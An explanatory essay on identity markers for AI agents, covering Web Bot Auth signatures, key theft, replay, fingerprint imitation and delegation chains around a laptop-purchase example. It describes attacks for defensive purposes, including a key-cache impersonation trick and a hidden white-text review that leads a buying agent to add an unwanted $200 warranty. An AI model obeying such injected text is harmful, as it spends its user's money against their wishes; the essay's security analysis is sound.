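# Digital signatures, hardware attestation, watermarks and model fingerprints as identity markers for AI agents

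## What an identity marker has to do for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that uses other software to carry out tasks for a person or an organisation, such as searching, writing messages, placing orders and making payments. That other software may also be an agent, run by a stranger. An identity marker is any sign that an agent shows, or leaves in its output, from which another party infers who or what the agent is. Digital signatures and hardware attestations rely on secret keys, while watermarks and fingerprints rely on statistical regularities in what a model produces. Both kinds of marker can be faked, by different methods that require very different amounts of resources.

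*Binding Agent ID* (2025), a proposal for tying agents to accountable users, works through an ordinary case, the purchase of a laptop. A user asks a buying agent for the laptop. The agent finds a merchant's agent, the two check each other's identity, the merchant's agent confirms that the laptop is in stock, and the buying agent pays within the limits its user has set. Only then does the merchant's agent confirm the order and start delivery. So even if every earlier step goes well, the buying agent has to send money to a stranger before anything has shipped. Some payment systems for agents build this order in. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a program pays for each request it makes, and *TessPay* (2026) describes the sequence as "pay-first, then response", a poor fit for expensive goods. (The paper proposes a rival design that verifies before it pays, so its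 authors have a reason to dwell on the weakness.)

Suppose the laptop costs $1,000 and is worth $1,200 to the user. The user gains $200 if it arrives and loses $1,000 if the seller keeps the money and ships nothing. A buying agent that knows nothing about this particular seller has to judge by sellers in general, so on average it gains by paying only if more than five in six of them deliver. If fewer do, it should not buy, even from the honest ones. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes current agents' inability to trust one stranger more than another at the start of a dialogue as a fundamental limitation.

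If honest sellers can show a marker and cheats cannot, the buying agent can pay only those who show it. This is conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only with partners whose marker one accepts. Once cheats can copy the marker with little effort or expense, they all will. The sellers who show it will then be the same mix of honest sellers and cheats as the whole market, so the buying agent can again expect only an average seller. How much copying makes the rule fail depends on the stakes and on how often the check for the marker is wrong.

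Biologists worked out this logic before anyone needed it for software. In 1964 William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carrier a conspicuous trait, makes the carrier respond to that trait in others, and leads it to help them at a cost to itself. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example of such a trait, which gave these "greenbeard" genes their name. *Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2010) shows that if carriers help only each other, the gene spreads whenever the benefit to the one helped exceeds the cost to the helper, even if the two share no other genes. The system is vulnerable to "falsebeards", which have the beard but do not help. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (Wu and Han, 2026) describes a gene that makes this kind of cheating difficult. Its protein sits on the cell surface and makes cells clump together, which protects them from acid. The same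 protein is the label, the means of recognition and the help, so a mutant can hardly keep the label without also helping. When Wu and Han mixed cells with and without the gene in equal numbers, carriers made up more than 80% of the clumps after 36 hours. Cells without the gene still got into the clumps and held back the carriers' growth, but when they started as about 1% of the population, they stayed near 1% in normal conditions and became rarer under acid.

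Most markers are nothing like that protein. Showing them is one thing and behaving well is another, and Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, modelled what follows. Each individual has one of *K* tags and either helps everyone with the same tag or helps nobody. In one simulation, 50 individuals began as cooperators with a red tag, and the benefit of help was twice its cost. Red defectors invaded after about 1,200 steps. Around step 4,500 cooperation came back under a blue tag, and by about step 6,000 blue defectors had found that one too. Cooperators outnumber defectors over the long run if

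$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{K+1}{K-1},$$

where *b* is the benefit and *c* the cost. With two tags the benefit must be more than three times the cost; with very many it need only exceed the cost. The result assumes that an individual who changes strategy is as likely to land on any one tag as on any other. If tag and strategy change separately, and rarely, the benefit has to be enormous. For software agents the generous assumption looks doubtful, since a cheat can copy a tag in milliseconds while honest sellers who move to a new one must first get buyers to learn it. A marker for agents has to be hard to copy in the first place.

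### Markers that rest on keys

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash therefore works as a short name for a file's exact contents.

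A key pair is two numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner's software computes the message's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the digital signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the matching private key made the signature and that the message has not changed since. If the merchant's agent signs its offer, the buying agent learns that the holder of a particular key made exactly this offer. An eavesdropper can still copy an old message with its signature and resend both, so well-designed protocols have the agent sign something new each time, such as a random number that the other side has just chosen.

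Attestation moves the signing key into hardware. The agent's software runs in an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is a part of a processor or a virtual machine that hardware isolates from the rest of the computer. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads, called the measurement. It then uses the key to sign a report containing the measurement, so a remote party can tell which software was loaded into the enclave.

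### Markers that rest on statistics

A watermark is a statistical pattern that someone deliberately puts into a model's output. A language model usually has several acceptable next words, and the software around it can use a secret key to bias the choice too slightly for a reader to notice. Anyone with the detection key can then measure how closely a text follows this bias.

A fingerprint is a regularity in a model's behaviour that a tester can use to identify the model. It may be a by-product of training, or the developer may have trained it in, for instance as a fixed odd answer to an odd question. Because the same prompt can lead to different actions on successive runs, one answer proves little, and the tester needs many answers and a test that will sometimes be wrong. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for agents, conclude from this variation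 that behaviour cannot serve as a signal of identity. That seems too strong, since a few hundred throws will show that a die is loaded even though no one can predict the next throw.

A test for an identity marker can produce false positives, where it accepts something that does not carry the marker, and false negatives, where it rejects something that does. Suppose one model answers a certain question with "blue" 70% of the time and all others do so 50% of the time. A tester asks the question 100 times and accepts the model as genuine if it answers "blue" at least 60 times. The false positive rate is then about 3% and the false negative rate about 1%. Raising the threshold to 65 cuts the false positive rate to about 0.2% but raises the false negative rate to about 12%. Which threshold is better depends on how many of the models tested are genuine. If 100 of 10,000 sellers run the genuine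 model, a threshold of 60 accepts 99 of them along with about 280 others, and a threshold of 65 accepts 88 along with about 17 others.

These rates describe sellers who don't try to pass. A seller who knows the question can set its software to answer "blue" 70% of the time, which the false positive rate doesn't account for.

### Forging, theft and imitation

Someone fakes a marker when they are not entitled to it but get a checking party to accept it. Forging means producing a new valid marker without the secret that is supposed to be needed to make one. Theft means using a genuine key or marker that belongs to someone else. Imitation means changing a system's behaviour until the system passes for another one.

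*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of an AI system, roughly one per chat session, and makes a related distinction between two attacks. In the first, which is close to forging, an attacker invents an ID and attributes it to a respected issuer. The issuer can prevent this by signing the IDs it gives out. In the second, the attacker takes a genuine signed ID and attaches it to their own system. The signature is still valid, so this attack needs a different defence, such as binding the ID to each output of the instance it belongs to.

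Stealing a private key is much easier than breaking the mathematics of a sound signature scheme, since it takes only one careless company. Theft of a software key is also hard to notice, because copying the key leaves the original in place and, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, nothing distinguishes the copies from each other. They cite a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run their agents on shared API keys, which are plain strings that grant access to whoever sends them. Requiring a fresh signature with every request makes an intercepted token useless without the private key, but it doesn't help if the private key itself has leaked or the owner lends it out. Chan and colleagues think owners will hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation, which assumes that the ID has a reputation worth keeping.

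Imitation mainly threatens fingerprints. An imitator may not need to steal a secret, only to train or adjust one model until its answers pass for another's. This is easy when the test uses a few known questions, but it should be harder when the test draws on a wide and unpredictable range of behaviour, perhaps as hard as building the imitated model itself.

### What a marker might identify

The buying agent needs to determine whether the laptop will arrive. A marker usually provides evidence about a different question, and much of the confusion about agent identity comes from conflating the two.

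A signature identifies the key holder, whoever controls the private key. Someone must then vouch for the link between that key and the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. In A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, an agent publishes an Agent Card that lists its name, address and skills. The publisher may sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for its contents, so a malicious operator can publish whatever card it likes. Even an honest issuer can make mistakes. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish verifiability from accuracy, since a buyer can be certain who issued an ID even when the information in it is false.

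A marker may instead identify a model. A fingerprint does this, and so does an attestation if its measurement covers the model's files. Knowing the model is not enough to tell the buying agent how a seller will behave, because two sellers can run identical copies, one instructed to ship promptly and the other to take the money and stall.

The buying agent would most like to recognise a disposition to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that a tag unrelated to an agent's policy, the rule by which it acts, does not help two players reach a cooperative equilibrium, a state in which both cooperate and neither would gain by switching alone. Such equilibria become possible when the players respond to how similar their policies are, but policies are much harder to inspect than tags. *AgentDID* (2026), an identity scheme for agents, acknowledges that credentials stay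 the same while an agent's condition changes, and adds a live check in which the agent has to complete a probe task. The probe can show that the merchant's agent is running and able to do the job, but a swindler's agent would also pass it.

Identity can affect an agent's conduct indirectly, through its operator's interests. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) predicts from an economic model that sellers will take less advantage of buyers when the sellers' identities are authenticated and lasting and future trade is valuable, because their past conduct stays attached to them. According to the same paper, this effect is undone when identities are easy to replace, when ratings do not carry over between platforms, or when an update puts a new model behind an old name. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, adds that one adversary can manipulate a reputation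 system by creating many identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. These arguments are only theoretical so far, but they explain how a marker that reveals nothing about an agent's character could still make it sensible to pay a seller, provided the seller would lose more by cheating than the payment is worth.

Four questions therefore matter for any marker: what it certifies, who can produce it, how hard it is to fake, and whether the thing certified predicts conduct. The simplest marker in use is a line of text in a web request that names an AI system. As Chan and colleagues observe, any attacker can mimic this string, so it certifies nothing, is trivial to fake, and gives the buying agent no reason to expect that it will receive a laptop.

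## A signed web request, and what the signature establishes

When a browser or an AI agent requests a page from a website, it sends a short message in HTTP, the protocol of the web. The message contains a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), an address and headers, which are lines of labelled text. It may also include a body, such as a completed order form. The program gives its own name in the User-Agent header. For example, the crawler that collects pages for Google's search engine uses the name "Googlebot".

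Impostors have a motive to copy Googlebot's name, because the robots.txt files that many sites use to ask some automated visitors to keep out often admit Googlebot. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) looked for impostors in 40 days of traffic to an institution's 36 websites. Most well-known bots sent nearly all their requests from a single network; for Googlebot the share was 99.62%. Where one network accounted for more than 90% of a bot's requests, the researchers treated requests from other networks as suspect. Eighteen bots had suspect requests, including 33 of 9,103 for Googlebot and 381 of 15,132 for Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. The researchers concede that an unusual network is not proof of an impostor, since Google might, for example, have a contract with a Spanish telephone company. But the institution's filters had turned away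 many impostors before they could be counted, so the true rate of copying may well be higher.

A program can also leave its name out. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that gave every visitor a different set of invented facts. They then asked chatbots about the sites and used the answers to identify which visitor had fetched the page. Of the 18 chatbots that repeated any of these facts, six drew on pages fetched under the name of an ordinary browser. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, seemed to rotate through a long list of such names.

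Site owners can also recognise a bot by its IP address, and OpenAI publishes the addresses its search crawler uses. This suits a company with its own stable addresses, but many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses pass from one customer to the next. An agent could instead agree on a password with each website, but that is unworkable for an agent that may visit any site. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) gives these problems as reasons for Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which the agent signs its requests and any website can check the signature without having dealt with the agent before.

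### One request, step by step

ChatGPT agent operates a web browser on its user's behalf. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, told it to visit a page on his site and published the headers that arrived. The User-Agent header described Chrome on a Mac, but another header gave the operating system as Linux, and neither mentioned ChatGPT. Three other headers identified the visitor. Signature-Agent gave the web address of ChatGPT, where the signer publishes its public keys. Signature-Input listed what the signature covered and its settings, and Signature contained the signature.

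The signature covered the domain of Willison's site, the request method, the path of the page and the Signature-Agent header. Because it covers the domain, nobody can reuse a signature from one site on another.

The first two settings are times. OpenAI's software created the signature at 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025, about two seconds before the request reached Willison's server, and set it to expire exactly one hour later. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. The next setting is a nonce, a random string for this one request. A tag, "web-bot-auth", then identifies the signature's purpose. Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard from 2024 that other protocols also use, and a signature made for one of those protocols should not be accepted here. The last important setting is the key identifier, the SHA-256 hash of the public key. Anyone who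 has the key can recompute its identifier, so nobody can attach a trusted identifier to a different key.

To make the signature, the agent's software writes the covered components and their values line by line, adds the settings as a final line, and signs the resulting text with its private key. It does not send this text, so the server must rebuild it from the request. If a single character differs, the check fails.

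Before that, the server needs the public key. If it has none stored for this signer, it uses the address in the Signature-Agent header to fetch the key directory, a small file at a fixed location on the signer's website. *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, by the security company Castle, reproduces OpenAI's directory, which contained one key, valid from 1 January to 8 August 2025, with the same identifier as in Willison's request. The server picks the key with the matching identifier, confirms that the signature has not expired, and uses the key to check the signature against the rebuilt text. It then keeps the directory for a while so that it doesn't have to fetch it again for later requests.

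A genuine request can fail at the rebuilding stage. SeatGeek, a ticket marketplace that wrote its own check for ChatGPT's signatures, lists several mistakes that cause this, including putting a second pair of quotation marks around a value that already has one and assuming that the components always come in the same order. Web Bot Auth therefore has false negatives too, though they come from programming errors rather than chance.

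Meunier and Major also warn against a shortcut that would let an attacker pass as ChatGPT without breaking the cryptography. Suppose a shop's server keeps all the keys it has fetched in one list and searches the list by identifier alone. The attacker first sends a request that points to his own directory, and the server adds his key to the list. He then sends a second request that points to ChatGPT's directory but is signed with his own key. The server finds his key in the list, verifies the signature, and records a visit from ChatGPT. OpenAI cannot detect or stop this, because the server never consults OpenAI's directory. To prevent it, the server has to store each key with the address that published it and accept the key only for that address.

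### How the protocol developed, and who uses it

Meunier works at Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up website traffic. He announced the first two drafts in April 2025. The May 2025 version of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) recommended the Signature-Agent header but did not require it, so a server might have to find the key some other way, for instance in a public list. Meunier asked agents to add a nonce and never to reuse it while the signature was valid. His sample directory had a field where the agent could state its purpose.

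The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on 23 October 2025. The group was due to send a finished specification for approval in April 2026, according to the timetable on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, but it missed that date. Meunier and Sandor Major of Google, who had joined as co-author, were still revising their own draft in August. The working group adopted it as version 00 on 1 September 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared.

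The September 2026 draft makes the Signature-Agent header compulsory and leaves nonces to the general standard. It also ties an agent's identity to the address of its directory, so an agent can replace its key and remain recognisable. Other revisions narrow the protocol's claims. In May 2025 Meunier wrote that websites could validate a service's "identity" and listed reputation management among the reasons for signing. The 2026 draft uses "identifier" instead, drops reputation management, and adds a long account of what a verifier may not conclude.

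OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that signs its agent's requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser that ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers signs its outgoing requests, and four companies that protect or host websites (Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel) check the signatures automatically. Pages from two of those companies are consistent with this. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as verified and gives the address of its key directory. HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Agent* describes it as "one of the few automation clients" that identify themselves cryptographically, which suggests that most agents still don't sign. HUMAN sells signature checking, so it has no obvious reason to understate how common signing is.

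Wider use of signatures could make it harder for visitors who don't sign their requests to get access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) foresees a two-tier web in which sites give identified agents access and restrict anonymous ones. Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is not evidence of anything about the sender, including whether it is a machine, but an online shop that has to choose which visitors to slow down may still count a missing signature against them.

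Web Bot Auth covers only one side of a laptop purchase. The buying agent signs its request and the merchant's website checks the signature, even though the buying agent has to send money first. The IETF group's charter limits it to websites meant for people and expressly excludes interfaces between agents. But the general standard also allows replies to be signed, so a merchant's agent could sign its offers in much the same way. What follows applies to signatures from either side.

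### What a valid signature leaves open

Meunier and Major write that a valid signature proves that "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message". This means that a person or program had access to the private key, and that the covered components have not changed since signing. A merchant can therefore tell that today's visitor controls the same directory as the customer who paid promptly last month, and no outsider can claim that customer's record by copying a line of text. Meunier and Major name this continuity as the protocol's first objective. But the signature does not establish most of what a buying agent would like to know about a seller.

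The signature doesn't establish which model wrote the message. The signing software is an ordinary program that sits between the model and the network, and it signs anything the operator passes to it. If the merchant replaces a careful model with a cheaper one, its offers will still carry valid signatures. The signature would also be valid if an employee typed the offer by hand.

The signature also doesn't establish whose instruction the agent followed. Cloudflare classes ChatGPT agent's access as "intermediary", meaning end users can control it. One user may ask it to buy a laptop, and another may ask it to reserve every laptop in the shop for resale. Both requests arrive with valid OpenAI signatures, and the IETF's charter rules out authenticating the users behind them.

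An agent may send its request through a remote browser. In Cloudflare's example, a user asks an agent to book the best round trip to New York, and the agent may use a browser run by a different company. Under Meunier and Major's rules, the agent can sign the request first, and the browser company can then add its own signature, which covers the agent's. The airline then knows that the browser company forwarded a request signed by the agent. It does not know whether the agent authorised the browser company to act for it, or whether the user wanted this flight.

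Instructions can also come from someone other than the user or the operator. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text that the agent will read and the model will treat as an instruction. Suppose a customer review on the merchant's site contains, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to add a $200 warranty. The buying agent follows it, its software signs the request, and the merchant receives a valid order for a laptop and a warranty. Such an attack requires no change to the signing key, and Otsuka and colleagues observe that it requires no change to the model either.

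A signed message may be false. A merchant's agent can sign "in stock" when the warehouse is empty, and the signature will still be valid. The agent could also sign "in stock" for one customer and "sold out" for another a second later. This contradiction would be discovered only if someone compared the two messages. The signatures would then show that both were signed with the same key, which could not be shown with unsigned messages.

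A promise is harder still to verify, because nothing at the time of signing settles whether the agent will keep it. If the agent signs on Monday that the laptop will arrive by Friday, the operator may go bankrupt on Tuesday, or the model may act differently. For this reason, Otsuka and colleagues hold that no credential can guarantee what an agent will do. The signature does preserve the words of the promise, so the buyer can show later that the merchant broke it. But Meunier and Major write that nothing stops an agent from abandoning its address and setting up another, and that they designed the protocol for honest clients who want to be recognised. A dishonest agent can therefore escape a bad record for roughly the price of a new domain name.

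### Replay, and the parts nobody signed

For an hour after ChatGPT agent visited Willison's site, anyone who had copied its signed headers could have replayed them to fetch the same page in ChatGPT's name, unless the server had stored the nonce and rejected its reuse. Replaying a page view does little harm, but replaying an order for a laptop could buy a second one.

Someone who sees a signed request may be able to do more than repeat it, because the draft requires an agent to sign only the domain and the Signature-Agent header. A signature over those two alone is valid for any method, path and body at that domain until it expires. If an agent requests a laptop's product page with such a signature, valid for 24 hours, anyone who sees the request can place orders in the agent's name until the signature expires. Encryption between the agent and the site hides the headers from eavesdroppers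 on the network, but not from companies that relay the site's traffic or anyone who can read the server's logs.

ChatGPT's signature also covered the method and the path, so it was valid for fewer requests. It left out the query string, the part of an address after the question mark. If a shop puts the quantity there, someone who handles the request on its way can change 1 to 10 and the signature will still verify. The signature didn't cover the body either, which is where most shops put the order. An agent can protect the body by adding a header with a hash of it and signing that header. Meunier and Major decided not to require this, since most automated requests have no body and a compulsory hash would force agents to hold a whole upload in memory before sending it. That seems reasonable for crawlers, but it is the wrong default for agents that spend money, and a merchant would do well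 to refuse any order whose body the signature does not cover.

Nonces prevent exact repetition only if the server records each one and rejects it the second time. A site that receives 100 signed requests a second would have to remember 360,000 nonces if signatures last an hour, and about 8.6 million if they last a day. All the machines that serve the site would have to share the list, or an attacker could use the same request once on each. The September draft lets each site decide whether to do this.

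One week after the working group began, Patton (2025), a colleague of Meunier's at Cloudflare, wrote to the IETF's mailing list on HTTP that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared the mechanism "may be insufficient" for its purpose. They proposed that the signature also cover a value tied to the encrypted connection, so that a copied request would fail on any other connection. But many sites sit behind a relay such as Cloudflare, which ends the visitor's connection and opens a new one to the site. A site that checked the signature itself would see a different connection from the one the signature covers. Meunier and Major kept their protocol independent of the connection so that signatures remain valid through relays. Sites that let the relay check signatures could use a relay and still be protected against copied requests, and those are probably the majority of sites that check at all.

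### Stolen keys and shared keys

Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism, so the owner of a stolen private key cannot announce that it is void. The owner can only remove the matching public key from the directory and wait for each server to fetch a fresh copy. In the draft's sample directory, a copy stays valid for 86,400 seconds, so a server that fetched it just before the removal would keep accepting the thief's signatures for another day. In May 2025 Meunier advised owners to notify the affected websites if they could, but according to the September draft, the protocol gives them no channel for doing so.

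Meunier and Major say that a server should not discard its stored keys when it cannot reach a directory. Otherwise, a short outage at OpenAI would make every ChatGPT request unverifiable. The rule is sensible, but a thief who could take the owner's directory offline might be able to use a stolen key a little longer.

An attacker can impersonate an agent without stealing its private key. Anyone who can change the key directory can add their own key, and servers will accept it as readily as the original. The operator therefore has to protect the directory, an ordinary file on a web server, as carefully as the signing key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes binding agents' keys to hardware, which makes them much harder to copy but doesn't protect the directory. An intruder who controls the agent can also still use the hardware to sign requests.

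Many agents can also share a key without any theft. An operator can run thousands of copies of one agent at once, and the easiest arrangement is to let them all sign with the same key. OpenAI's directory, in the copy that Castle printed, held a single key, so every ChatGPT agent session that summer presumably used it. If a shop blocks this key because of one reseller, it turns away all of ChatGPT's other customers. Trusting the key because of a thousand good customers gives the shop no protection against the next bad one. Conditional cooperation based on a shared key relies on the past conduct of everyone who has used it, which predicts the next user's conduct only on average.

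Separate keys would solve this, and Meunier and Major recommend them for agents that an operator wants to tell apart. The rule against an operator reusing a key for different purposes has weakened from "must not" in the May 2025 draft to "should not" in the September 2026 draft. Few organisations seem prepared to use separate keys, since Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 21.9% for those that treat their agents as independent identities. However, if every user's agent had its own lasting key, websites could track that user across the web, so the draft advises against such identifiers. When more copies of an agent share a key, customers are harder to track, but merchants are also less able to recognise a particular customer.

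### Why the signer can still deny it

In law and cryptography, non-repudiation means that someone who has sent a message cannot later credibly deny it. Meunier and Major forbid agents to authenticate with a secret that they share with the website, partly because the website could then have written the message itself, which would destroy non-repudiation. With a key pair, only the agent's side can sign, so it can no longer claim that the website wrote the message, although it still has several other ways to deny responsibility.

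Suppose a merchant ships a laptop because it received a signed order, and the operator of the buying agent refuses to pay. The operator may point out that the signature covers the request's domain, method and path but not its body, so nothing ties the signature to a laptop or a price. If the signature covers the body, the operator may claim that someone stole the key. The merchant can hardly refute this, since copying a key leaves no trace on the original. An operator who concedes that its agent signed the order may still blame an injected prompt, perhaps one on the merchant's own pages, and deny that anyone on its side wanted the laptop.

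The merchant may even struggle to prove that the key belonged to the operator. When the merchant's server fetched the directory, it could tell from the encrypted connection that the file came from the operator's website. A third party sees only the merchant's saved copy, which the merchant could have written. By the time of the dispute, the operator may have replaced the key and removed the old one from its directory, which is good practice. Operators can also sign the directory, but they do so with the keys listed in it, so a dishonest merchant could generate a key, write a directory that assigns it to the operator's domain, and sign that directory with it. Meunier and Major state that authority over the domain comes from the connection and that the extra signature adds nothing to it.

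A signed order still has some value in a dispute. A judge may not believe an operator's claim that its key was stolen, particularly if the operator reported no theft and kept using the key for weeks. The merchant can also protect itself beforehand with a contract that makes the operator responsible for everything signed with its key, whether or not the operator intended it. The merchant must first find out who the operator is to make such a contract.

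## From a key to an accountable operator

A valid signature ties a web request to a key, but it doesn't identify who is responsible if an agent orders a laptop and the bill goes unpaid. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes to close that gap by giving each running instance of an AI system its own ID. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to find that plane's maintenance record as well as facts about all planes of its type.

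### What the ID would contain

The ID starts with an identifier in two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to the instance. Attributes come next, either included in the ID or linked from it. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with these attributes: a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

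Chan and colleagues illustrate these links between agents and their sub-agents with a telephone scam. A user tells an agent to swindle people by phone, and the agent starts several sub-agents, some of them at other companies. Each sub-agent gives its ID to the telephone service before it makes a call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from a sub-agent to the agent that started it, and the logs of the company running that agent lead to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also trace IP addresses, so the ID might only save time. It would not save time if the telephone service accepted agents without IDs.

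The issuer would be the deployer, the company that runs the AI system for its users, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer can create a new identifier for each new chat. But a user who copies an old conversation into a new chat breaks the link between the two, and someone who runs a model on their own computer has no deployer. For such people, Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues certificates to websites. An automatic issuer could serve everyone but would have very little information about them.

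Existing cryptography can show that an ID is genuine and belongs to the instance that presents it. But a shop must also trust the issuer, a problem that Chan and colleagues leave aside. Even an honest issuer may let its information go out of date. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had never updated the system card.

### Who would demand it, and who might object

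An honest user gains little from showing an ID unless the other side asks for one. Chan and colleagues expect the demand for IDs to come from governments, which could make banks ask for one before a large transfer, and from websites, which could slow down agents that show none. Their precedent is HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, which became the norm without central enforcement after browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked it. They recommend only limited trials of IDs for AI systems, mainly where agents make payments or contact people, and they want agents without IDs to keep their access.

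Their paper also sets out the case against IDs. Even if an agent's ID is random and reveals nothing about the user, the times and details of the agent's activities may reveal something. Websites can track an agent across the web by comparing the IDs they have seen, much as they track people with cookies. Someone could steal the deployer's table linking IDs to user accounts, or a government could demand it. To certify that nobody has hijacked an agent, an auditor might have to read everything the user and the agent have written to each other.

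Other objections concern control. Advertisers, political campaigns and governments could try to influence a particular person's agent once they can recognise it. Companies could rank users by their agents' records and turn some away unfairly. If agents with IDs come to deal only with each other, people who dislike the system may have to join it anyway.

Chan and colleagues reply that an ID can disclose different attributes to different parties, so perhaps only the authorities would see who the user is. They would require IDs only where the stakes are high, and they would not let investigators treat an ID as conclusive, since an impostor may have used it. These measures would protect users better from prying businesses than from governments, because a state that can give orders to the issuer can get around selective disclosure. The technology also doesn't stop a website from demanding IDs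 for trivial purposes.

### What airlines did instead

Some companies go further than slowing down unidentified agents. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines, in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), announced steps to keep "unauthorized, third-party personal AI agents" off its own platforms and out of bookings made through travel agencies. It warned that customers who share their passwords with agents can expose their data and may end up with purchases they didn't intend, and pointed out that a person has to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no explosives. United may also have commercial motives that better IDs would not remove. In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the analyst Henry Harteveldt suggested that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers, and that flight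 searches by bots cost it money.

Delta reportedly takes the opposite approach, letting agents book through a customer's own account and holding the customer responsible for what the agents do. This comes from Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a second-hand account based on a webinar by a company that sells credentials for agents. According to the same article, United acted after seeing misuse, but United's own statement is only about what might happen. Other companies are also divided. CBS News reports that Southwest lets ChatGPT users view its flights, and The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform* reports that Amazon has blocked Muse, an agent from Meta, while Walmart has partnered with it.

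A ban is hard to enforce against an agent that logs in with its user's password. Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, reports that banks and airlines find it increasingly hard to tell customers from their assistants. In an example from the webinar, Sarah gives her household's AI assistant the login to her frequent-flyer account so that it can watch fares, and one night it spends 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have wanted to fly somewhere, or an intruder may have taken over the account, but the airline can tell only that somebody with the right login spent the miles.

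Under the rule attributed to Delta, Sarah answers for everything that happens on her account, so there is always an accountable person, even if nobody can identify the agent. This means Sarah bears the loss when someone hijacks her assistant. The rule also requires an account, so it doesn't help two agents that have never dealt with each other.

### A chain of permissions, link by link

An agent could instead carry proof of who authorised it and for what. Suppose Ana authorises an agent to buy her a laptop. That agent hires another company's discount-finding agent, and this sub-agent places the order with a shop that has never dealt with any of them.

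Ana and both agents each have a decentralised identifier (DID), a name that the owner's software makes from a public key. Anyone can use the name to look up a small document that contains the key, so the owner can prove control of the name with a signature. Nobody has to approve a DID, so the shop learns nothing about Ana from the DID alone. She also needs a verifiable credential, which is a signed statement by an issuer about the holder of a DID. Her bank checked her passport when she opened her account, so it can issue a credential stating that this DID belongs to a customer whose identity it has verified.

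Next, Ana signs a grant of authority. According to Biometric Update's summary, the World Bank advises that every grant record whom the agent represents, who made the grant, which agent received it, what the agent may do, for how long, whether the grant is still in force and whether the agent may delegate its authority. Ana's grant allows the buying agent to spend up to $1,200 on one laptop by Friday and to delegate the task once.

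The buying agent finds the sub-agent through its signed A2A Agent Card, but only the operator vouches for the card's claim that the sub-agent is good at finding discounts. The buying agent then signs a second grant, which lets the sub-agent spend up to $1,000 on one laptop by Wednesday and forbids it to delegate further.

The sub-agent's operator may be running thousands of copies at once. It can tell them apart with SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, which Otsuka and colleagues consider the most mature option for authenticating agents. Before issuing a certificate, SPIFFE's software checks details such as the user account the program runs under and the hash of the package that contains it, so another program on the same machine can't get the sub-agent's certificate just by asking for it. The certificate doesn't cover the instructions in the program's prompt, and it is useful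 to the shop only if the shop accepts the operator's own certificate authority.

The shop works backwards from the order. It checks that the sub-agent signed the order, that the buying agent's grant names this sub-agent, that Ana's grant names this buying agent, and that the bank signed Ana's credential. It also checks that both grants are still valid and that the buying agent's grant permits nothing beyond what Ana's permits. If the buying agent allowed the sub-agent to spend $1,500, which is more than Ana's grant permits, the shop should refuse.

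Signatures are enough to establish the two middle links of the chain, as long as nobody has stolen a key. For the links at either end, the shop relies on the bank's statement that the DID is Ana's and the operator's statement about which program holds the sub-agent's key. The shop also doesn't know who the operator is unless the operator has its own credential, perhaps from a company register. The World Bank found that methods for proving that an agent represents a company still need work.

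The shop could not yet buy standard software that checks the whole chain. Some tokens name both a user and the agent acting for that user, but in April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for tracing authority through several agents. Even with a common format, shops would need a common vocabulary. If one grant covers "electronics" and the next covers "office equipment", a program can't determine whether the second is narrower.

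Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built and tested a system in which each organisation certifies its own agents. The organisations' certificate authorities recognise each other, but none may vouch for another organisation's agents. Each organisation also records the model, tools and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) it has approved for an agent, and the receiving organisation compares this record with what the agent is running. In simulated attacks on two organisations, the full system contained 84% of attempts, against 43% without it, when the models sometimes refused to comply. The checks caught every secretly substituted model, and every substitution succeeded without them.

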